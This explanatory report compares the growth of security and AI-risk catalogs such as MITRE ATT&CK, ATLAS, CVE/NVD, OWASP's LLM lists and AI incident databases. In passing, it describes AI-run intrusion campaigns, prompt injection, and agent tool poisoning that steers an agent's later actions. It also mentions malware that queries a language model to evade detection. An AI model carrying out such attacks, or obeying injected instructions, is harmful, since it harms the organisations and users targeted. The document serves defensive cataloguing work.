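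In version 20, MITRE added a campaign entry for the Mexican break-ins, but the closest new technique seems to cover only one step, using AI agents to carry information out of an organization.

MITRE has therefore documented attacks run by AI as cases, but has not added a technique for them. It added the GTG-1002 campaign fairly quickly, about five months after Anthropic disclosed it, while the measured lags for individual techniques ranged from 8 to 40 months.

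### A few entries account for most reports

Attackers use some entries far more than others, which affects how much a missing one matters. The best figures, now several years old, come from an analysis that Rahman and colleagues published in January 2024. It covered reports from 2008 to 2022 and used version 12 of ATT&CK. Of the 594 entries, 60 accounted for 66.2% of the 10,370 mentions, and 142 were never mentioned.

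Kumarasinghe and colleagues, also in 2024, reported a figure of only 109. The two figures differ at least partly because Rahman's team excluded many of MITRE's citations. It kept only English-language reports that described a real attack step by step and mentioned at least two techniques.

Attackers may still use a technique whose entry has no reports. In version 12, the Reconnaissance tactic had 43 entries but only 80 recorded procedures, or about two per entry. Discovery, which covers looking around inside a network, had 37 entries and 2,010 procedures, or about 54 per entry. Attackers surely research their targets far more often than is recorded.

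Resource Development, the tactic for getting tools and servers ready, accounted for only 2% of the procedures in version 12 of ATT&CK. Yet 69% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used one of its techniques, Develop Capabilities. Some entries that look unused in incident reports may therefore describe common activity that only AI developers, or other companies whose services attackers use, can observe.

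Neither count from 2024 can reveal techniques missing from ATT&CK, because both started from its own entries and references. When Rahman and colleagues checked their results against 125 later reports, they again used only reports whose publishers had listed the ATT&CK techniques involved. Those reports contained 333 different techniques, including 18 of the 19 the team had identified as prevalent.

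The uneven use of entries does, however, help convert a count of missing techniques into a share of missed activity. The 534 less common entries averaged 0.06% of mentions each, and the 60 common ones averaged 1.1%. The queue estimate suggested that ATT&CK lacks 16 techniques. These would make up about 1% of all activity if they resemble the less common entries, and about 15% if they resemble the common ones.

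### "Forever techniques" and the rise of cloud accounts

In MITRE's ATT&CKcon program, Brian Donohue argues that attackers rarely change their methods, which suggests that the lower figure is usually closer. He blames the impression of constant change on new technologies, differences in what defenders can see, and the security industry's obsession with novelty.

His employer, Red Canary, has data to support him. Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026) reports that at least one of the ten most common techniques appeared in 46% of its detections over the past five years, and at least one of the top 20 in 63%. The company calls these "forever techniques". Matt (2026) writes in *AI and browser threats stand out in the 2026 Threat Detection Report* that the top ten seldom gains more than two or three new techniques in a year.

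The ranking can't show how complete the catalog is, though. Red Canary links its detection rules to ATT&CK entries "whenever possible" and counts techniques through those links, so a technique without an entry can't appear in the ranking, however common it becomes. ClickFix first made the top ten in 2025, the year MITRE gave it an entry. Before that, Red Canary could count such attacks only under other headings. Some of the stability Donohue describes may therefore come from using a fixed list.

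Red Canary's own data also contains a large exception. Cloud Accounts, the use of valid accounts to get into cloud services, rose from the 46th most common technique in 2022 to the fourth in 2023. Red Canary (2024) detected it 16 times as often as the year before and at three times as many customers. Alsop (2024), in *Red Canary detects spike in cloud account compromises*, quotes the company's security chief, Keith McCammon, calling the rise "unprecedented in our dataset". The technique ranked first in 2024 and 2025. Two techniques that misuse email rules also climbed, and Rowe, in *Shifts in threat landscape*, reports that all three were in the top five of one of the company's yearly rankings.

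Some of this rise came from changes in what Red Canary was looking for. The company says that when an unexpected technique ranks near the top, it is almost always because the company has turned its attention to a new area of technology, such as the cloud. According to Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026), detections of attacks on user identities rose by 850% in 2025, partly because more customers had bought identity products and partly because the company had become better at detecting risky logins. Cloud Accounts is also a very broad entry, since nearly all malicious activity in the cloud requires a valid account.

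Even if most of the rise was real, it didn't expose a gap in ATT&CK. Cloud Accounts already had an entry when it ranked 46th, so defenders had a name for it before it became common. ClickFix is better evidence of a gap, because it spread while it had no entry of its own.

Rankings of common techniques also depend on where the data come from. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) covers an analysis by Picus Labs of more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. The most common technique was Process Injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate program while it runs. Data Encrypted for Impact, the main technique in ransomware attacks, fell by 38%. Each of the four sources below ranks a different technique first.

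| Source | Period | Evidence | Most common technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 2008–2022 | Published reports on attacks | Ingress Tool Transfer (copying tools into the victim's network) |
| Red Canary | 2025 | Threats detected at customers | Cloud Accounts |
| Picus Labs, in Security Boulevard | 2025 | Malicious files | Process Injection |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts banned by an AI developer | Develop Capabilities |

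An attacker who logs in to a cloud service with a stolen password may leave no malicious file for Picus to analyze, and someone who asks an AI model to write malicious software may never attack a Red Canary customer. Even together, the four sources could miss a technique that isn't in ATT&CK, because they all classify what they find using ATT&CK's list.

### New techniques or faster old ones

Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that attackers use AI to do familiar things faster. Red Canary describes AI-powered threats as "an evolution in tooling, not a revolution in attack techniques". Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that attackers used AI in 2025 to "accelerate and optimize their existing techniques". CrowdStrike found that attackers who used AI increased their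 operations by 89% that year.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated an AI-assisted campaign against a Mexican transportation organization, as well as government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers ran a chatbot interface on their own servers. Inside the victims' networks, they relied on two methods much older than chatbots, using tools that were already there and running simple scripts to handle and steal data.

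These companies could be missing new behavior. Red Canary says it has only a limited ability to tell attacks that use AI from those that don't. If the new behavior takes place on the attacker's side, a company that watches victims' computers will see the same techniques as before. Check Point calls AI the "operational core" of the Mexican government break-ins, a judgment that relies on material from the attacker's servers.

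A few techniques may be new in themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) mentions malware that queries a language model while it runs, to avoid detection. An analyst could file this under command and control, since malware has long contacted outside servers for instructions. But a language model can supply code or text that the attacker never wrote, so blocking known instructions may not help. MITRE's editors have to decide case by case whether such a difference deserves its own entry.

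Mandiant also mentions distillation attacks, in which someone copies the abilities of a company's AI model, typically by collecting large numbers of its answers. This doesn't require breaking into anything, so its absence from ATT&CK may be a matter of scope.

The techniques that are most clearly new are those that target AI, such as prompt injection. Attackers who have used AI as a tool have mostly followed steps that ATT&CK already describes.

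That record may soon be out of date. Guru and colleagues studied the misuse of generally available models up to March 2026. They note that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, can find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. On October 30, 2026, 17 days after version 20 came out, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ready-made AI agent software intended for security testing. The kind of orchestration that made GTG-1002 unusual may therefore become common.

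Faster attacks could make the catalog less useful even if it listed every step. The ransomware attack of 2021 lasted five days, which gave defenders several chances to notice a listed technique and respond. An AI agent that took the same steps in an hour might set off the same alarms, but defenders would have much less time to respond.

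## How other security catalogs have grown or fallen behind

ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix has grown by about 4.5% a year since 2021. Growth may be slow because attackers rarely need new techniques, or because MITRE has a small staff and demands evidence. Other security catalogs cover younger fields, accept weaker evidence or count smaller things, so comparing them gives some idea of how much each of these differences affects growth.

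### ATLAS and its first five years

MITRE ATLAS is a catalog of attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a model learns from. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics. Fourteen of the tactics and several techniques came from ATT&CK. The two tactics specific to AI are now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on the model).

| Version | Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Case studies |
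|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| 2.2.0 | October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 140 | 42 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 101 | – | – | – |

The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes. The fourth comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI that cites the official changelog, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the same number of techniques. The last row comes from the data file that MITRE (2026) modified on May 27. A third-party copy of that file gives a count of 101, which almost certainly leaves out sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together had already reached 140 six months earlier. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the total has probably risen since.

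From launch to May 2026, the number of techniques grew by about 28% a year ((101 ÷ 30)^(1/4.9) − 1). At that rate it doubles in less than three years, while ATT&CK, at its own rate, would take about 16 years.

ATT&CK grew almost as fast when it was that young. It had 96 techniques when MITRE made it public in May 2015 and 266 in October 2019, an increase of 26% a year. Wider scope accounts for part of the increase in both catalogs.

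The same number of new entries also produces a higher percentage growth rate in a smaller catalog. Between October 2021 and September 2025, ATLAS gained 65 entries, or about 16 a year. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix gained about 31 a year over roughly the same period. ATLAS had the higher percentage growth rate only because it started with 47 entries and ATT&CK with 567.

### Two busy years

More than half of those 65 entries probably arrived in two releases in 2025. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that the spring release added 19 techniques, mostly for generative AI. MITRE lists 15 new entries for September. Without those two releases, ATLAS would have gained about eight entries a year, fewer than ATT&CK gained in its slow year to October 2026.

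The September batch came mainly from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had built its own matrix of attacks on agents and worked with MITRE to fit parts of it into ATLAS. By Zenity's count, the collaboration added 14 techniques and sub-techniques, which enlarged the catalog by about 14%.

Those 15 entries also cover only eight behaviors if each family is counted once, because ten of them belong to three families. In one family, for example, a technique covers finding out how an AI agent is set up, and three sub-techniques cover the agent's built-in knowledge, its tools and the events that trigger it.

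MITRE had already included the Zenity batch in the 66 techniques, so it doesn't explain the jump to 84. A better explanation is Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs with companies that use or protect AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the phase that ended in April 2026 with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, but doesn't give the number in each release. ATLAS gained 28 entries in November and another 17 techniques by May, so the project could account for most of the growth in those months. Zenity also contributed again, working on a case study that inspired a new technique. The case was SesameOp, malicious software that received its commands through an OpenAI service for building AI assistants.

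Some additions to ATLAS described things attackers were already doing. The spring 2025 release included Impersonation, which ATT&CK already covered. In November 2025, MITRE added a 16th tactic, Command and Control, which is one of the oldest ideas in ATT&CK. ATLAS had started with 16 tactics and dropped to 15 by September, so MITRE may have been restoring a tactic it had removed. Part of ATLAS's growth, like ATT&CK's, comes from applying familiar descriptions to a new setting.

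Fast changes in technology also make the catalog's terms outdated. In September 2025 MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots, and plugins were an early way to connect them to other software. Vectra AI's guide, which covers releases up to February 2026, still lists the old name in its table of techniques.

MITRE has tried to shorten the wait for new ATLAS entries. Updates came at irregular intervals of up to seven months in the early years, but MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects, counted 29 tagged versions of the ATLAS data by spring 2026. MITRE also now investigates some incidents as they happen, starting with those involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks without continuous supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers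 New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped these incidents to ATLAS and looked for the steps that attackers depended on most.

The rapid investigations may shorten the lag more than the monthly releases do, because MITRE's staff investigate incidents themselves instead of waiting for submissions.

### Techniques that no attacker has used

Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS also admits attacks that only researchers have carried out. Since September 2025, each technique has carried one of three maturity levels:

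| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Works in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | Works in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | A real attacker has used it in an incident |

Only the third group would clearly meet ATT&CK's standard. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, insidejob's unofficial copy of one ATLAS entry, describes a technique in that group. An attacker tampers with a tool that an AI agent already uses, for instance by changing the tool's description, which influences the agent's later actions.

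The looser rule gives defenders earlier warning. In September 2025 MITRE added a third variant of prompt injection to ATLAS, which already had an entry for the technique itself. ATT&CK had no entry for prompt injection until October 2026, more than a year later. The same ATLAS release covered the use of an AI agent's tools to carry data out of an organization, and ATT&CK added a similar technique at least a year later, in version 20.

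But the growth of ATLAS is a poor measure of what attackers are doing, because a burst of research can enlarge it even if attackers change nothing. Some attacks listed as Feasible may never become practical. They might require access that a researcher has but a criminal would lack, or cost more than they would earn.

The maturity levels could make up for this. MITRE's website now lets users filter by level and hide techniques that attackers have yet to try. Researchers could also count only the Realized techniques in each release, which would be a fairer comparison with ATT&CK. They could then time how long techniques take to move from Demonstrated to Realized, which would directly measure how much warning ATLAS gives. MITRE introduced the levels only in September 2025, so the record is still short.

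The levels can also become outdated. If attackers start using a Demonstrated technique and nobody reports it, its label stays the same. ATLAS therefore shares ATT&CK's problem with unreported attacks, but the consequences are milder because a defender can at least look up the technique.

### A list of flaws that outran its curators

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a number to each publicly reported flaw in software or hardware. CVE-2017-0144, for instance, is the Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited in 2017. MITRE maintains the list for the US agency CISA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), usually within an hour.

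Analysts at the NVD then do what NIST calls enrichment. They score how severe the flaw is, classify its cause, add references and identify the affected products in a format that security programs can read. The last step takes the most time. Without it, a company's software can't check whether the company is exposed to the flaw.

The analysts generally kept up until 2024. An audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), describes what went wrong. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that their contractor couldn't bid for the next enrichment contract, but the contract lapsed in February 2024 without a replacement. CISA, which had supplied about half the database's funding in fiscal year 2023 (nearly $3.8 million), didn't renew its support. Enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May,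 but the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The auditors calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 records a month to do this, but it had never processed more than 5,000. Even a fully trained team with no other duties would have managed only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, an average of roughly 740 a month.

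The lapsed contract started the backlog but isn't the only reason it kept growing. NIST (2026) reports that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The auditors expected more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, nearly ten times as many as a decade earlier. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

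On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. It now prioritizes some flaws, including those that attackers are known to exploit, and marks the rest "Lowest Priority." It also moved all backlogged records published before March 1 into a category called "Not Scheduled." Most of the unfinished work no longer counts as waiting, so a measure of the backlog that leaves out either category will understate how much remains to be done.

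The change is sensible if the priorities are right. Most flaws never cause a serious break-in, and users can ask for a particular record by email. But NIST had already been slow to enrich some priority flaws. CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have exploited, and federal agencies must fix those within two weeks. NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 such flaws that needed it. The auditors chose the one-day standard, and NIST points out that none of these flaws remained in the backlog.

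In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE list was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. MITRE was still running the program for CISA in May 2026. A lapse would have done wider damage than the one at the NVD, because different companies use CVE numbers to confirm that they are talking about the same flaw.

Many organizations can submit records to the CVE list, and nearly 80% of the participants add their own severity scores, so that work can expand with the number of flaws. But NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for the rest of the work. CISA launched a second enrichment program in May 2024, but because of a lack of coordination, the two agencies had duplicated each other's tasks at least 21,000 times by the end of 2025.

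Letting submitters do more of the scoring would save time but might make scores less consistent. When the auditors had pairs of their own specialists rate 69 flaws, the two ratings were identical for only eight. The test was strict, since a difference on any component counted as disagreement, and NIST's analysts may agree more often because they have months of training. Still, the result suggests that a score depends heavily on who assigns it.

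The NVD's backlog is a real example of the queue in the earlier estimates of what ATT&CK lacks. The number of waiting records is public, so anyone can see that the analysts have fallen behind. At the 2025 pace, 27,000 records is about eight months of work. ATT&CK's queue forms before an entry appears, so if MITRE fell equally far behind, the public would see only a catalog that was growing slowly.

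### Why flaws outnumber techniques

In one year, researchers and companies are expected to report about 85 times as many flaws as the Enterprise matrix has entries. Most of the difference is because the two lists count different things.

The CVE list records flaws in particular products. If two companies each ship a device with the same password mistake, the list gets two records, while ATT&CK needs no new entry. A flaw also qualifies for a CVE record even if nobody has exploited it. New software steadily brings new flaws, but intruders can usually exploit them in familiar ways.

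Attempts to map the CVE list to ATT&CK show that many flaws can share one technique. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) uses a method from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that describes each flaw in up to three parts: the technique for exploiting it, the direct result, and anything further that the result makes possible. For example, if a flaw in a web server lets an outsider run commands and then steal passwords, the exploitation technique would be Exploit Public-Facing Application, an ATT&CK entry that already covers thousands of flaws in other servers. ATT&CK also has entries for running commands and stealing passwords, so the next such flaw will add a record to the CVE list but no new entry to ATT&CK.

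In this respect, a CVE record is closer to an ATT&CK procedure than to a technique. If MITRE numbered every procedure, ATT&CK would also grow quickly, and MITRE would probably have a backlog like NIST's.

The NVD's troubles are therefore weak evidence that technique catalogs will soon be overwhelmed. They are stronger evidence that catalogs of individual AI failures would be, because a list with a separate entry for every harmful output or successful prompt injection would grow faster than a small team could check it.

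### CAPEC, a list that may have stopped

CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is an older MITRE catalog, first published in 2007. It describes general ways to exploit weaknesses in software, such as inserting database commands into a web form. Most users are developers and testers who want to know how someone could attack a program, so CAPEC doesn't require evidence that intruders have used a pattern.

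CAPEC version 3.9, released in January 2023, had 559 attack patterns. It was still the current version more than two years later. In the first two of those years, MITRE published four new versions of ATT&CK.

A list last revised in January 2023 predates nearly all attacks on AI agents, so it is likely to have gaps at least in that area. Its contents may still be correct, because broad patterns age slowly and developers still have to defend against attacks that were common in 2007.

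Interest may have moved to ATT&CK, which has more users, and they can report what they see in real break-ins. CAPEC shows that a loose admission rule doesn't keep a catalog growing unless people keep writing entries.

### OWASP's lists of ten

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, limits its Top 10 for LLM Applications to ten entries, so the list does not grow. It ranks the main risks in software built on language models. The editors can add a new risk only if they drop, merge or redefine an old one.

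*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that prompt injection has been first on the list in every edition since 2023. Lower down, the 2025 edition added System Prompt Leakage, the exposure of the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, and no longer had a separate entry for Model Theft. People could still steal models, so when an entry disappears from a list of ten, it may mean only that the editors thought something else was more urgent.

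The numbers also show each risk's rank, so the same number can refer to a different risk when the ranking changes. Vectra AI's guide lists supply chain attacks as LLM05, which was correct in 2023. In the 2025 edition, supply chain is LLM03 and LLM05 is Improper Output Handling. A company that records its risks only by number could therefore defend against the wrong one.

OWASP starts another list when it needs more than ten places. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* mentions a second Top 10, for AI agents, and a third, for agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent to do particular tasks. The third list was still at an early stage in April 2026. Together, the new lists bring the number of places from 10 to 30. NIST (2026) similarly added a separate index for attacks on agents to its own classification of attacks on AI, in a draft released for comment on November 9.

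A short list is easy to read and keep current, and it gives developers a place to start, but it is much less useful for finding what is missing. ATT&CK's blank cells at least show a defender which known techniques to examine next, while the OWASP list offers no such guidance to a company that has dealt with all ten of its risks.

### What a growth rate depends on

| Catalog | What one entry describes | Evidence required | Growth per year |
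|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK (Enterprise) | A way of reaching an attacker's goal | Use in a real attack | 4.5% since 2021 |
| ATLAS | A way of attacking an AI system | A working demonstration is enough | 28% since 2021 |
| CVE | One flaw in a product | A report of the flaw, exploited or not | About 25% over a decade |
| CAPEC | A general way to exploit software | None from real attacks | None for at least two years after January 2023 |
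| OWASP Top 10 | A broad kind of risk | Contributors' judgment | Fixed at ten entries |

Age explains much of how fast a list of techniques grows. ATT&CK and ATLAS grew at nearly the same rate in their first few years, when their editors were still writing down what experts already knew. But a catalog's growth slows with age only if new cases can fit into old entries. They can't in the CVE list, which dates from 1999 and still grows about as fast as ATLAS.

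The effect of the admission rule is harder to isolate because ATLAS and ATT&CK both grew quickly while they were young and their standards of evidence were low. If ATLAS slows down over the next few years without changing its rule, age was probably the more important cause.

How broad the entries are may matter most, because editors can divide the same kind of attack into almost any number of entries. Prompt injection is one entry in OWASP's list, two in ATT&CK and at least four in ATLAS. Damianakis and Psounis divide it into six classes by how the injected text gets the model to obey, such as by looking as if it came from a more trusted source. They also collected 444,498 distinct instructions for prompt injection attacks from 20 public datasets.

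The catalogs also categorize attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that the NIST, ATLAS and OWASP schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Nobody can therefore find the gaps in one list simply by comparing it with another.

The six classes suggest a way to slow a catalog's aging. They are based on how a language model decides what to do with a piece of text, so most new tricks should fit under an existing class, as new software flaws fit under existing ATT&CK techniques. The claim that six classes are enough is presented as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. The risk, as with ATT&CK's broadest entries, is that a class covers too much to be useful.

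Money affects how fast a catalog grows and which parts grow. NIST fell behind when a contract lapsed and a partner withdrew its support, and ATLAS grew quickly when companies took part. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 contributors to the latest phase of Secure AI, including five banks and four security companies. This mix helps explain why so many of the new techniques concern AI agents in offices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't among the 16, although AI developers can see steps in an attack that the victims can't.

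## Continually updated catalogs of AI risks

ATLAS and the OWASP lists mostly cover attacks on AI systems, but AI can also cause harm without an attack. A program can wrongly flag a family for fraud, or a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice. Several groups keep continually updated catalogs of this wider range of risks. Three of the best known count different things, and none directly measures how fast new dangers appear.

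### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland built the AI Risk Repository from other people's lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for documents that classify the risks of AI in general. The searches found 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices ranked the most promising records first, so the reviewers screened only 7,945, and 43 documents qualified.

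The team copied each risk into a database in its author's wording, with the page number. They first tried to sort the risks with an existing classification of language model risks. When some didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again until every relevant risk had a place. The current scheme has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. A second scheme records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system's release.

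MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the size of each release:

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added | Risks per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

The additions sum to about 1,870, but the database holds 1,725 risks, so some of these figures are too high. The last one is the most doubtful, because the total had already passed 1,600 before version 4, so that version could have added at most 125.

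Even so, the database more than doubled in 16 months, growing about 83% a year. Much of that growth came from version 3, whose nine documents contained unusually long lists of risks. The team also records a risk again each time another author names it, so two authors who warn about leaks of personal data produce two records, and many of the 1,725 published warnings it has recorded overlap.

The number of categories has hardly changed. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes 23 subdomains in December 2024, and there were 24 a year later, after more than 600 risks were added in 2025. The new subdomain appears to be multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems collude, come into conflict or set off failures in one another.

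This could be because the subdomains are broad, closer to ATT&CK's 15 tactics than to its 706 entries, or because people already know the main kinds of AI risk. One subdomain, on dangerous capabilities, covers deception, weapons development, persuasion, hacking and AI systems that spread copies of themselves. A new danger in any of these areas would fit without a new category, much as every action in Anthropic's study of banned accounts fitted into ATT&CK. The team also left 13% of the risks out of the domains because the descriptions lacked detail or didn't meet its definition of a risk. These could include an unfamiliar danger that its author described vaguely.

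The repository is more useful for finding gaps in other lists. The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could themselves be harmed, appeared in just two documents.

New dangers can take a long time to enter the catalog, partly because the team excludes documents about a single category of risk. A paper that reveals one new danger doesn't qualify, so the danger must first appear in a broader classification. Documents that do qualify may also be added late. Five of the nine added in December 2025 dated from 2023 or 2024, including a British government paper written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

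Slattery and colleagues accepted half of the 44 documents that people recommended between May 2024 and March 2025, but only nine of the next 78. Authors may be producing fewer original classifications, or people may be suggesting less suitable ones. Staff time is also limited, since a single researcher extracts and sorts the risks for each update. The team planned quarterly updates in 2025 but released two.

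### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that it had more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports. The number of incidents has since at least doubled. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that classifies 1,600 of the database's incidents.

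Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to do with it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five questions:

- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help cause the harm?
- Was there actual harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the account?

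The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a second newspaper covers the event or a victim sues, editors normally attach the new report to the existing record, so heavy coverage of one accident doesn't inflate the count.

Editors count a near miss when, for example, a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because its safeguard worked. They also normally exclude forecasts, failures that occur only in testing, and security demonstrations without a real victim.

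Some of this excluded material goes into a class called "issues", for harm that hasn't yet happened or that nobody has detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that reports of unrealized risks had piled up in the review queue because the definition of an incident required an event.

Even real events can be hard to count. Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this should count as one incident or one per family. A similar problem arises when a chatbot repeats the same error to thousands of users. Editors can label a repeat as a variant if the system, causes and harm are much the same, but they must still decide which repeats to record.

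### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, leaves most of these decisions to software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with a news service covering more than 150,000 articles. The service groups articles about the same event and passes on about 1,000 events involving AI each day.

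Language models sort these events into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events. They then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if two of the three articles about an event first labeled an incident describe only possible harm, the event becomes a hazard. Another model writes the summary, fills in details such as the type and severity of harm, and compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file to catch duplicates.

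By early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, 12 times the 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker. Much of the difference comes from the rules for what counts as an entry. On December 1, the OECD listed a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause a global asset collapse. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude that warning as a forecast. The OECD also adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to become separate events, so a trial a year after an accident could count as a new event.

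In November 2024, the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier events to match. Until it finishes, a jump in the data at that date could come from the change in method.

### What growth means in each catalog

| Catalog | What one record represents | Number of records | What an increase may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk named in a published classification | 1,725 | Authors wrote more or longer lists |
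| AI Incident Database | An event in which AI allegedly did harm or nearly did | At least 1,600 | More events reached the press and the editors |
| OECD monitor | A news event about actual or possible harm | About 19,533 | News outlets covered AI more |
| ATT&CK (Enterprise) | A way of reaching an attacker's goal | 706 | MITRE documented more methods, old or new |

Suppose a criminal clones an executive's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money. If a newspaper reports it, the AI Incident Database gains one incident, and the OECD monitor gains one or more. ATT&CK gains a procedure example at most, because it already has entries for voice phishing and creating fake audio. The MIT repository gains nothing unless somebody publishes a new classification that mentions such fraud. If criminals did this 1,000 times, the two incident catalogs could grow a lot while ATT&CK and the MIT repository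 stayed the same.

Incident catalogs also need a denominator that reflects how much people use AI and for what. The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI has become safer, because neither accounts for use. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates, and they expect wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language reports to be overrepresented.

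The mix of incidents may be more informative than the total. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of reported incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by unreliable or insufficiently capable AI fell. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. These shares also reflect press interest, since a fake video of a politician is easier to report on than a flawed hiring program. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides its own data into 14 themes and finds that coverage is rising for some, intermittent for others and declining for others still.

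Such trends also depend on classifying incidents consistently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the eight language models in the test did worse than chance at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' joint answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the team had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, so the model might do worse on new ones.

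### The proposal to adapt ATT&CK to frontier AI

ATT&CK gives a company's security staff a list of methods to defend against, but none of these catalogs does the same for AI developers. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose such a list for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Like ATT&CK, it would take the attacker's viewpoint and be divided into tactics, techniques and procedures. Developers could then look for gaps in their defenses and stage realistic attacks.

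One of the two proposed catalogs, "effect on model", would list ways to manipulate an AI model, such as tampering with its training data or getting around its safeguards. It would build on ATLAS but use headings that make sense to machine-learning engineers. ATT&CK's columns suit intruders who move through a network in stages, but someone can attack a chatbot just by typing a prompt.

The "effect on world" catalog would list ways to use a model against other people. One tactic might be a hacking campaign, with techniques such as sending personalized phishing emails on a large scale or having AI agents find and exploit software flaws. Other tactics could include propaganda and weapons research.

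Ee and colleagues would include real cases, demonstrations, and methods that research suggests are possible. This is looser than ATT&CK's current rule, but a method of biological attack should be listed before anyone uses it.

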